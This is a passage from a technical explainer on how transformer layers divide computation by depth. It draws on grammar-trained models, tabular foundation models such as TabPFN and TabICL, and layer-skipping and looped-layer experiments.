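Sentences that mix two-way and three-way splits are harder, because three neighbouring tokens may form a triple or only look like one because a pair follows a suitable token. The best method for this problem, the inside-outside algorithm, works in two passes. The inside pass goes up the tree and calculates which symbols could have produced each stretch of tokens. The outside pass goes back down and uses the rest of the sentence to discard readings that don't fit.

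Parley's models with 6 and 12 layers reached the best possible loss on these sentences, but the three-layer models never did, even with wider vectors and about 10 million training steps. In both deeper models, the most abstract symbol that Parley probed, one split below the start, was fully readable by the middle of the network, and the second half refined the prediction.

Both the 6-layer and the 12-layer model identified that symbol around the midpoint, which agrees with the evidence that layers in larger and smaller language models match by relative depth. If the task alone set the depth of each step, the 12-layer model could have identified the symbol at about the same layer number as the 6-layer model. The task seems to determine the order of the steps, up the tree and then down, while the number of layers determines their spacing. The midpoint also resembles the four-stage scheme's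 boundary between building features and forming predictions.

Parley changed both the number of layers and the kind of sentence in this comparison, so the two halves could come from either the spare layers or the need to resolve ambiguity. Training the deeper models on fixed trees would separate these explanations.

Training checkpoints give better evidence that the task affects how computation is spread across layers. Early on, when the model had learned only which tokens tend to follow the previous two, its prediction was almost unchanged after the first few layers. Once it had learned the deeper rules, the computation extended through the network. The architecture and the network's input and output ends stayed the same, so the change must come from what the model had learned to compute.

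*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) compares one-layer and two-layer models on identical grammars. The second layer improved the final result when the grammar allowed the model to learn one level at a time, in steps that build on one another. Otherwise, the two models were nearly indistinguishable.

### Models for tables

A tabular foundation model receives a table in which some rows have labels, such as patients whose diagnosis is known, and predicts the missing labels. The model doesn't have to assemble words, the order of the rows carries no information, and the output is often a choice between two classes. *Is One Layer Enough?* compares six of these models with language models and adapts the four stages of inference to tabular data.

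| Language models | Tabular models | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Latent mapping | Early layers finish the work of the input encoder |
| Feature engineering | Feature engineering and labelling | Features form around the known labels |
| Prediction ensembling | Prediction ensembling | Clear only in TabPFN v2 and TabPFN 2.5 |
| Residual calibration | Prediction calibration | Layers adjust probabilities more than they change the ranking of answers |

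With a separate output decoder trained for each layer, all six models predicted well from early layers, which leaves fewer layers for forming the answer.

Skipping a single layer reduced performance most when the layer was early. When a middle or late layer was skipped, the following layers usually restored most of the performance. TabICL and LimiX-2M lost less performance than the other models when an early layer was skipped, and both process the table more thoroughly before their main layers. LimiX-16M lacks that preprocessing and depended more on its first few layers. The six models differ in other ways too, but this pattern suggests that the first stage completes the processing that the input encoder has not done, and therefore that the stage arises from how the input is encoded.

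The last layer mattered less than it does in language models, except when TabPFN models predicted a number instead of a class. In that case, skipping it clearly hurt performance, perhaps because the decoder has to distinguish up to 5,000 ranges of values. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its final stage may exist partly because it has so many possible outputs.

The middle layers seem less specialised. *Is One Layer Enough?* trained three small tabular models: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer six times. The single layer run once was clearly worse, but the looped layer performed about as well as six separate layers, with a fifth of the parameters. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) found something similar for images. It approximated the image model DINOv2 with two repeated blocks, which recovered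 96% of its linear-probe accuracy, and with three, which recovered 98%. These models need the depth, but much of it can consist of the same computation repeated, which is hard to explain if every layer performs a distinct step of the task.

### From small models to large ones

Small trained models can show that a cause is sufficient. Parley's grammar contains no facts or word fragments, yet models trained on it build abstract information up to the middle layers and refine a prediction after them, so a language model doesn't need stored knowledge to develop that division. Researchers can also change one thing at a time in small models, as Blayney and colleagues did with ρ, whereas training large models from scratch to do this is too expensive.

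The Parley results can't show that the same cause operates in Llama, because Parley's sentences all call for the same algorithm and training scored only the last token. In ordinary text, some predictions need almost no computation and others need several steps, and the same weights have to handle both. The family-story experiments of Curth and colleagues suggested that a layout that follows one task's steps may not persist in a model that also has to do other tasks. To test this, researchers could train one model on several grammars with different numbers of levels, then compare the layers at which it finishes the same step in each.
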